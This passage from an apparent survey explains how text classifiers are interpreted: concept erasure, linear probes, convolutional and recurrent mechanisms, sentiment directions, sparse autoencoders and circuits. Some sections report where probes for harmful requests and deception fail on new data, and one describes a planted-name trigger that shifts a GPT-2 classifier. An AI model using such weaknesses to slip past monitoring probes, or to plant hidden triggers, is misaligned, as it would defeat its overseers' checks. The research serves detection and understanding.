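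LEACE doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties either. Suppose half of our reviews are positive, and comedies make up 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. Suppose also that, within each genre, a score averages 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. It then averages 0.8 for comedies and 0.2 for other films, so it still reveals something about genre. To make these two averages equal, an eraser must either stop the score from separating positive from negative reviews or make it depend on genre among reviews with the same label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this dilemma arises whenever a two-valued label and a two-valued property are associated. Their experiments used images, but the proof applies to vectors from any source.

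Something like this may have happened in an experiment on biographies in *LEACE*. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered the accuracy of a profession classifier only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, possibly because gender was still readable among people with the same profession.

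Researchers can also choose a probe by what happens when they change the vectors along its direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes in a small transformer read a variable accurately but mostly failed this test. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed when the researchers used the test itself to set the penalty's strength. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in an image model that counts objects, where middle-layer vectors influenced the answer although probes could read little about the count from them.

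### Do probes read meaning or wording?

A probe for an abstract property such as toxicity may only be detecting the words that go with it. One check is to train a word-count classifier on the same texts, as Lee and Kondor did for toxic language and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Their classifier used only TF-IDF scores, which are weighted word counts, and reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a random text with the property gets a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) For ten emotions, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 63.6% for a probe and 54.6% for TF-IDF, compared with 10% for guessing. TF-IDF therefore achieves about five sixths of the probe's gain over guessing.

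*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests scored above 98% on test data from the datasets they were trained on, and that word-count models scored nearly as high. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on other datasets.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a better result on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe ones. Probes on four language models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. Both were tested on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on.

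The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on an independent set of prompts, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds.

Even the probe's clear win on XSTest might come only from the language model's pretraining. A text classifier trained on 450 prompts has no information about words that aren't in them, while a probe can use what the language model learned in pretraining, including which words are similar. Lee and Kondor's TF-IDF classifier for toxicity improved from 0.84 to 0.90 when the number of labelled texts rose from 500 to about 5,000. A fairer comparison would use a text classifier that also benefits from pretraining. *Structured but Silent* (2026) included a classifier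 on pretrained sentence vectors when it tested whether a model's activations reveal which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes scored 79%, while the sentence vectors and two word-count methods all scored about 62%.

### Moving a probe to new data

Wording can't explain every successful probe. Several research groups have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers given only the wording were close to chance on most of the datasets these groups used. But a probe that succeeds without relying on wording may still not have found a general representation of truth.

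*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.95 for truth probes on data like their training data. Some also worked on other datasets, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. That is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, although a probe trained on the second set scored 0.99 on it. The directions learned from the two sets were almost at right angles.

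The models may still have a shared representation of truth despite these failures. In both studies, training on several datasets together produced probes that worked much more widely. A probe trained on one dataset can use anything that happens to correlate with truth in that dataset, as the probe for comedies used praise.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence for this explanation in probes that detect deception. The directions a probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read example texts for each main direction of variation in the activations and judge which directions reflected deception in general. In one test, probes restricted to the best-rated directions closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the new data, but in another they closed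 only 25%.

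## What do convolutional and recurrent classifiers compute?

Probes and concept erasure test for properties that a researcher chose in advance, such as tense or parts of speech. For small convolutional and recurrent networks, researchers have also described much of how the network calculates a label from the words. Most of this work is on sentiment, and it suggests that these networks mainly add up evidence from single words and short phrases.

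### Which phrases count in a convolutional network?

In a convolutional network like Kim's, each filter scores every n-gram of a given length, and the network keeps only the filter's highest score. For each label, the output layer multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds up the products. Each score comes from one n-gram, so *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) could split a label's total into contributions from individual n-grams.

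Every filter must return an n-gram, even if nothing in the text fits. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, give the example of a positive product review in which a filter that counts towards the negative label returned "looking and offers". They suspected that the network effectively ignores the low scores of such n-grams, and looked for a threshold that separates these scores from informative ones.

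Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold and replaced all scores below it with zero. They chose the lowest threshold with a "purity" of at least 75%. For example, if a filter counts towards the positive label, a threshold of 2 has a purity of 75% when the filter's highest score reaches 2 in 400 texts and the network labels 300 of them positive. On the film-review sentences of MR, this method removed about 44% of the scores that the output layer normally receives, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so it had been contributing almost nothing useful.

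### What does one filter detect?

A filter's score for a three-word n-gram is the sum of three word scores, one for each position. The table shows some of these for a filter trained on reviews of electronics.

| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
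| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |

"Not" has a strongly negative score in the middle position, which more than cancels the positive score of "good". This keeps "is not good" from counting as praise, but the evidence for the negative label has to come from another filter.

One filter can also detect several unrelated patterns. Jacovi and colleagues grouped the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold by which word positions scored high. For one filter trained on Yelp reviews, 83% of the n-grams were like "was super intriguing" and "also well worth". The other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong", which Yelp reviewers use almost entirely in phrases such as "can't go wrong". When the filter's window covers "go wrong when", it doesn't include "can't". The filter would presumably respond just as strongly to a complaint about what can go wrong when you order online, so it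 has learned a dataset cue.

Describing a filter by its highest-scoring words is therefore misleading. In the electronics model, the best n-grams in real text scored 30% lower on average than the best possible combinations of words. Some words score highly in a position only because they rarely appear there next to other high-scoring words, so the score never affects a prediction. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to mislead the classifier with nonsense phrases, but they didn't test it.

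### Retraining on a few words

In *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, Marzban and Crick (2020) tested how many words a convolutional network needs for sentiment analysis. They trained one on IMDb film reviews and rated each word by how strongly its vector activates the filters of the first layer, ignoring whether the effect is positive or negative. They then trained networks from scratch on parts of the vocabulary.

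| Words kept | Number of words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,363 | 85.3 |
| Highest-rated 5% | 1,169 | 84.4 |
| Random 5% | 1,169 | 64.3 |
| All except the highest-rated 5% | 22,194 | 74.5 |

The highest-rated 5% of words are nearly enough, and with about 5,000 test reviews, the 0.9-point difference could be chance. The random 5% is a weak comparison, because most words in any vocabulary are rare and many reviews would contain hardly any of the selected words. Without the highest-rated words, the network still scored 74.5%, so the remaining words also contain a lot of evidence.

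Marzban and Crick also shuffled the five positions within each first-layer filter, froze the filters and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 81.4%, so this network seems to depend little on word order within a window. However, they had removed stop words before training. Standard stop-word lists include "not", so the network may have had little chance to learn about negation.

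### Finding a recurrent network's stable states

A recurrent network updates its state h with every word x:

h<sub>t</sub> = F(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

The state often consists of hundreds of numbers, and plotting them one by one reveals little. Researchers can instead look for fixed points, which are states that don't change when the input is blank, so that F(h\*, 0) = h\*. They start from states the network reaches while processing real texts and adjust each one until the update barely changes it.

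Near a fixed point, we can approximate the update by a linear formula, much as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. This is called linearisation:

Δh<sub>t</sub> ≈ A Δh<sub>t−1</sub> + B x<sub>t</sub>

Here Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point. The matrix A describes how much of the displacement remains after one more word, and B describes how the new word moves the state. Along certain directions, A multiplies the displacement by a factor λ with each word. If λ is 0.5, 0.1% of the displacement is left after ten words. If λ is 0.999, 84% is left after 175 words.

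*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) analysed four kinds of recurrent network on three sentiment datasets. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, it found about 500 approximate fixed points close to a single curved line. This line is called a line attractor because the network's state quickly returns to it when pushed off, but can rest almost anywhere along it.

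Positive words moved the state one way along the line, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. These shifts lasted for about 1,000 words, much longer than the average review of 175 words, while shifts in most other directions faded quickly. The output layer predicted the label from the state's position on the line.

We can write this position as a running sum:

s<sub>t</sub> = λ s<sub>t−1</sub> + v(x<sub>t</sub>)

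where v(x) is the evidence from a word. Suppose "great" counts +2, "slow" counts −1, other words count 0, and λ is 1. For "Great food, slow service, great staff", the sum goes 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3, and the review is positive. Any other order of the words also ends at 3, because the final sum is each word's count times its weight, exactly as in a linear bag-of-words model.

The long memory is essential. If λ were 0.5, "Great food, great staff, slow service" would end at −0.19, and the network would classify it as negative because the praise's contribution would have mostly decayed.

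The running sum is a simplification. The linear formula predicted the LSTM's next state after a single word with an error of about 10%, but these errors built up over a review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A simple recurrent network without gates also behaved differently on Yelp, where its state oscillated. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks mostly counted positive and negative words, but speculated that another mechanism might detect phrases like "not bad".

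### Labels determine the shape

A line of stable states is enough for a recurrent network to distinguish two labels. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on other kinds of labels and found that the stable states formed different shapes.

| Labels | Example | Shape of the stable states | What the network tracks |
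|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate categories | AG News, three topics | Triangle | Two differences in evidence |
| Four separate categories | AG News, all topics | Tetrahedron | Three differences in evidence |
| Three or five star ratings | Yelp, Amazon | Flat surface | Roughly, sentiment and intensity |
| Two labels that can occur together | GoEmotions, two emotions | Flat surface, a square in artificial data | A separate total for each label |

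Three categories need only two dimensions because the output layer uses softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 7, 5 and 3. In the news network, each corner of the triangle stands for a topic, and a word like "football" pushes the state towards the sports corner by about the same amount wherever the state is. This suggests that word order has little effect on the prediction.

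The networks tracked how strong the language was as well as whether it was positive or negative, even though star ratings could in principle lie along a single line from bad to good. One "horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor". "Okay" counted as evidence for three stars, which a sum of positive and negative words couldn't express.

Aitken and colleagues predicted the number of dimensions without looking at the network. They counted how often each word occurs with each label and calculated how many independent patterns are needed to describe those counts. Star ratings needed two patterns, which matches the two dimensions found in the networks. The computation these networks learn therefore depends heavily on the word statistics of their training data.

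The match isn't perfect. Three emotions that can occur together should produce a cube, and they did in artificial data, but on GoEmotions the shape was nearly flat. Aitken and colleagues suspect this is because few of its comments have more than one of these labels. The shape also depends on training, and a stronger penalty on large weights collapsed the tetrahedron for AG News into a square. In the square, sports was opposite business in 26 of 30 runs and opposite science and technology in the other four. This again reflects word counts, because words that are evidence for sports tend to be evidence against those two topics.

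### How "not" changes the next words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing mechanism. They first trained a network on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. The table applies the rule for "not" to our earlier nine-word review, counting "good" as +2 and "bad" as −2.

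| Word | Plain running sum | Sum with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| it | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −2 | 2 |
| it | −2 | 2 |
| was | −2 | 2 |
| actually | −2 | 2 |
| quite | −2 | 2 |
| good | 0 | 4 |

With the rule, the opposite review ends at −4, so the sum can now tell the two apart.

The trained network applies such rules by moving its state off the line. "Good" and "bad" push the state along the line, while "not" pushes it sideways, into a region where the next words have different effects. The state then drifts back, and the effect of "not" fades.

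The same happened in a GRU, another kind of gated recurrent network, trained on real Yelp reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found its modifiers by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two" and "worst". After "not" or "extremely", the state took five to ten words to return to the line. Nearly all the sideways movement caused by modifiers was in two dimensions.

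They then removed this sideways movement after every word but kept movement along the line. The network stopped responding to "not" and "extremely" in test sentences, and its accuracy fell by about four points, about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the sideways directions for context.

The GRU also gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Its initial state amplified the first words, as the word "extremely" would, and the effects of the last words hadn't yet faded to their long-term level. Removing the extra weight at the beginning lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points, and removing it at the end lowered accuracy by only 0.05.

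### How much of the gap do modifiers explain?

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo next added the same mechanisms to a bag-of-words model. In simplified form, a word that follows a modifier contributes

β + a e<sup>−d/τ</sup> γ

where β is the word's normal weight, γ is a second weight that applies only after modifiers, and d is the distance from the modifier in words. The modifier's strength is a, and τ sets how long its effect lasts. Suppose "bad" has β = −2 and γ = 4, and "not" has a = 1 and τ = 4. Directly after "not", "bad" contributes about +1.1. Four words after it, "bad" contributes −0.5. The full model had 400 modifiers and three sets of second weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

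| Model | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With modifiers and extra weight at the beginning and end | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| Recurrent network without gates | 92.96 | 89.55 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the GRU leads the bag of words by 2.27 points. The extended model recovers 2.06 of those points, or about 91%, and modifiers alone recover 81% of the gap. The network without gates barely responds to modifiers and does no better than the bag of words, as we would expect if modifiers explain the difference.

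The IMDb result is less clear, because the extended model beats the GRU but recovers only 60% of the LSTM's lead over the bag of words. The Yelp result shows only that a sum with modifiers can nearly match the GRU's accuracy. The removal experiment is better evidence that the GRU relies on modifiers.

### When should a network tie with word counting?

If a network mostly adds up evidence from words, it should score about the same as a well-trained bag-of-words model, except where context changes a word's effect. This would explain why recurrent networks often have little or no advantage in topic classification, since a word like "football" points to sports in almost any context. Context matters more in sentiment classification, where a word like "bad" can be part of praise.

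An n-gram model should gain from context too, because it can give "not bad" its own weight. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Yelp reviews, n-grams improved a linear model by about two points, nearly the same as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's gain from modifiers and position. A recurrent network may therefore have very little advantage over a good n-gram model on such reviews.

The account doesn't explain why a network would do worse than a bag-of-words model. The LSTM in Scherp and colleagues' comparison scored 18 points below an SVM on ohsumed. A recurrent network can in principle compute the same sum as a bag-of-words model, so the LSTM presumably failed to learn good weights for medical terms from only 3,357 abstracts.

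Poor training, rather than the mechanism, can also explain why a recurrent network does no better than a bag of words. In the 2019 study of line attractors, no recurrent network beat the bag of words on IMDb, and the LSTM scored 86.9%. A year later, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's LSTM scored 91.6%, two points above the bag of words.

None of these studies directly tested whether context explains why a network leads on some datasets and not others. One way to test this would be to split the test texts by whether a modifier stands near an opinion word. If context is the explanation, the network's lead should come almost entirely from the texts with such a modifier.

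### Other tasks and larger models

Not all recurrent classifiers have such simple stable states. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studied networks that classify requests by what the user wants. On SNIPS, a dataset with balanced labels, the networks' states again occupied few dimensions and ended in a separate region for each label. But unlike in the work on sentiment and topics, the number and type of fixed points varied with the network's size and design. On ATIS, which has some rare labels, the regions for those labels were less distinct.

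It is also unclear how far the account applies to transformers, which don't update a single state word by word. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) found hints of similar behaviour in a network built only from attention, but left transformers themselves to future work. The account is more closely connected to state-space models, a newer kind of language model that updates a state with each word. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that how long these models retain information is an explicit part of their design, so researchers don't have to search for it after training.

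Two studies of GPT-2, a small transformer language model, found a separation similar to the one between word evidence and modifiers. Both replaced some of the model's activations with those from a contrasting sentence and measured how the output changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) found that swapping a positive word for a negative one had the strongest effect in the first few layers. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), the effects of negation peaked around layers four and five and depended mostly on a few attention heads. Neither study shows that GPT-2 adds up the evidence as a recurrent classifier does.

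BERT must do more than add up fixed word weights. On MR, it beat the SVM by nine points, even though the SVM could use phrases of up to three words. BERT might still add up evidence, but with better estimates of what each word means in context.

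## What has been found inside pretrained models that classify text?

The recurrent classifiers that add up evidence from words learned to do so from labelled reviews, but a network can also learn to track sentiment without labels. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted linear classifiers to its 4,096 units and found that one unit was especially predictive of sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units.

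The network also used this unit when it generated text. With the unit fixed at +1, it wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit fixed at −1, it mostly wrote complaints. The other units may contain the same information about sentiment, so the gap of 0.6 points doesn't show that they contain almost none. To find out, somebody would have to remove the sentiment unit and test the rest.

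The network did less well on Yelp reviews. A classifier using all its units scored 95.2%, above a bag of words with TF-IDF (93.7%) but below a linear model on n-grams (95.6%). Radford and colleagues suggest that a network trained on product reviews learns little about hospitality or atmosphere, and that it relies mainly on the last few sentences of a long review.

### One direction for sentiment

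A network can also represent a property as a direction, a weighted combination of many units. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. They used template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and compared five methods:

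- the difference between the average vectors of positive and negative adjectives
- the weights of a linear probe
- the line between the centres of two clusters, found without labels (k-means)
- the direction in which the vectors vary most, also found without labels (PCA)
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that changing the vectors along it changes the model's output as much as possible

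In GPT-2's first layer, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. All five methods used the same adjectives, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But the directions also worked on ordinary web text, where GPT-4 judged that 78% to 89% of the words at the two extremes of each direction had the expected sentiment.

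Tigges and colleagues then tested whether Pythia uses the direction. They took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and, in a single layer, replaced one text's value along the direction with the other's. The table shows how often this reversed the model's prediction, using the best layer for each method. SST consists of phrases and sentences from film reviews.

| Method | Template reviews (%) | SST (%) |
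|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Difference of averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

On SST, DAS did at least three times as well as the other methods, but it has an advantage because it is trained to change the model's output. Makelov and colleagues had argued that methods like DAS can create "interpretability illusions", in which changing a direction affects the output although the model doesn't normally use that direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

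Tigges and colleagues also used DAS to measure how much a larger Pythia model depends on the sentiment direction. They prompted the model to classify SST reviews and kept only the correctly classified reviews that contained a comma, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction from every token in every layer cut accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%.

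### Sentiment at commas

Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it at every token, even though commas carry no sentiment themselves. Pythia seems to store a phrase's sentiment at the comma after it and use that stored value later. Replacing each comma's entire vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, so most of the useful information at commas seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

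A second experiment used stories in which, for example, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous", and Tigges and colleagues measured the difference between its scores for the two words. Replacing the vectors of the words before the commas with those from an opposite story reduced this difference by 38%, and replacing only the vectors at the commas reduced it by 37%.

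Punctuation mattered more when the relevant words were further back in the text. In stories with a full stop after each preference, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the words before them, and this rose to 1.15 times when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference.

Newer models also store information at punctuation. Zhang and McCoy could read a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vector at its full stop in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. This is a reason not to dismiss attention to punctuation as noise, since a comma with a high attention weight may be passing on the sentiment of an earlier word such as "boring". However, the result doesn't show that the models use the stored information.

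Negation also affects the sentiment direction. In 27 phrases such as "don't doubt it", the negated word usually crossed the direction's midpoint between GPT-2's first and tenth layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* reports the strongest effects of negation around layers four and five, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* reports that simple negation, sarcasm and several other kinds of context had their strongest effects in the last layer. A peak in the last layer is hard to interpret because changing that layer affects the output directly, even if the model processed the negation much earlier.

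### What fine-tuning changes

Pythia classified these reviews without further training, but BERT has to be fine-tuned first, which could change its representations. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers and doesn't make BERT forget what it has learned about language. How much the network changes depends on the task. Learning to identify grammatical dependencies changed most of the network, while the inference dataset MNLI seemed to involve much shallower changes. Fine-tuning also had less effect on representations of sentences from outside the training domain.

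Zhou and Srikumar (2021, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*) studied five tasks and found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves how the examples are arranged. Much of a fine-tuned classifier's representation of a text therefore probably comes from pretraining.

Even so, fine-tuning can produce classifiers that work differently, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs showed. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such differences with a mode connectivity test. They mixed the weights w₁ and w₂ of two fine-tuned models in varying proportions:

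w(α) = (1 − α) w₁ + α w₂

They then varied α from 0 to 1 and measured the loss, which is higher when a model fits the test data worse. If, for example, both models have a loss of 0.4 but an equal mixture of them has a loss of 0.9, the two models are separate solutions with a barrier of higher loss between them.

Juneja and colleagues found such barriers between models trained on the same dataset, whether MNLI, the paraphrase dataset QQP or the grammaticality dataset CoLA. The models for each dataset formed clusters, with barriers only between models from different clusters. The clusters also differed in how they handled unfamiliar data. Models in one MNLI cluster behaved like bag-of-words models, while those in another relied on simple rules about syntax.

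### Neurons that seem to change their meaning

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the result can depend on which texts we search. They looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking objects out of pockets or bags.

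The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents a particular concept.

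Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore often similar, but they differ from dataset to dataset. The researchers recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

### Sparse autoencoders

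Neurons are also hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For an activation vector x, it computes feature values z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> z + b<sub>dec</sub>

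ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard loss function:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |z<sub>i</sub>|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction that uses two features with values 2 and 1 and has a squared error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.5. A perfect reconstruction that uses twenty features with a value of 0.5 each has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × (20 × 0.5) = 1, so training favours the first one. The TopK version drops the second term and keeps only the K largest feature values.

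To name a feature, researchers often have a language model compare texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't and suggest what the first group has in common. But a feature may not be a stable part of the original model, because the features a sparse autoencoder finds can depend on the random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that are never active.

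If these features match the concepts a model uses, they should help detect those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two labels. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, trained directly on the activations of the language model Gemma 2.

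Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the other available methods improves test scores. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its score on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes lowered the average test score slightly.

They expected the autoencoder to help more under difficult conditions, but it didn't:

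| Difficulty | What they varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced labels | 5% to 95% of examples with one label | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over a linear probe |
| Different test data | Eight datasets, some translated or with altered names | Often worse than a linear probe |

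An autoencoder probe can fail on new data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it would have to be described as detecting the English phrase "living room" rather than living rooms in general.

Peng and colleagues point out that the reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier based on it is at a disadvantage. The experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues show that an ordinary probe is usually the better choice when we already know what to look for, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

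### Finding unknown cues

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when we don't know what to look for. Researchers must choose a property before training a probe, while an autoencoder produces a list of features, which they can search for those that predict a label. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used this approach to find concepts in news headlines that predict readers' engagement. The approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than word sequences, topic models or prompting a language model. Researchers can then check each hypothesis directly on the texts, so a faulty feature does less harm.

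Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a dataset cue in one of their datasets, which contains texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single autoencoder feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which has nothing to do with how either writes. However, an ordinary linear probe run on 2.8 million tokens of other text also responded most to punctuation, so the researchers could have found the cue without an autoencoder.

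Another feature helped identify likely labelling errors in CoLA. It responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labels as grammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 sentences, their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25%. A linear probe trained on CoLA's labels, including the wrong ones, could also find such sentences. But where the vote and the label differed, the feature matched the vote considerably more often than the probe did.

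### Circuits for a classification decision

Features and directions describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. To explain a decision, researchers also look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that can perform the task largely by itself.

Tigges and colleagues found a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 for their template reviews. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie", and others combine information from all three positions to predict the next word. Replacing the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb with those from an opposite review reversed 97% of predictions, while replacing only their values along the sentiment direction reversed 58%.

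Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced how a GPT-2 classifier uses a dataset cue in real film reviews. They put one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, but inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

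The circuit has two main parts. The first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, adds information about the name to the name's vectors. A few attention heads in the last two layers then carry this information to the final token and shift the prediction towards the label associated with the name. Disabling these heads greatly reduced the cue's effect and changed little else.

Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much of the effect the circuit explains by taking reviews containing a random name and replacing only the activations along this path with those produced by the "negative" actor's name. The table compares the effect of this replacement with that of inserting the name itself.

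| Test reviews | Accuracy, random name | Accuracy, "negative" actor | Accuracy, circuit only | Share of effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 57% |
| Negative | 72.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 | 69% |

The rest of the effect must come from other parts of the model, probably including later feed-forward layers, which the researchers found to play a similar role. These percentages also apply only to a planted cue, not to how the classifier handles the rest of the review.

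*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads. It uses linear regression to find which features in one layer predict features in the next, and which last-layer features predict a sentence's label. The circuit shown for CoLA includes features for words ending in "-self", for hunger or thirst, and for final punctuation. Whether a sentence mentions hunger has nothing to do with its grammar. The paper attributes a link between the hunger and "-self" features to words that often occur together in the data.

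In tests that removed features, these circuits did about as well as those found by an older, slower method. But regression finds features that vary together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. The circuit also ends in a predictor fitted to CoLA's labels, so it partly describes the dataset rather than a decision GPT-2 would make by itself.

Methods that intervene in the model can fail too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests one such method on a task that isn't classification, in which GPT-2 has to identify which person a sentence refers to. The circuits the method found scored between −0.85 and 0.42 on different versions of the task, where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour.

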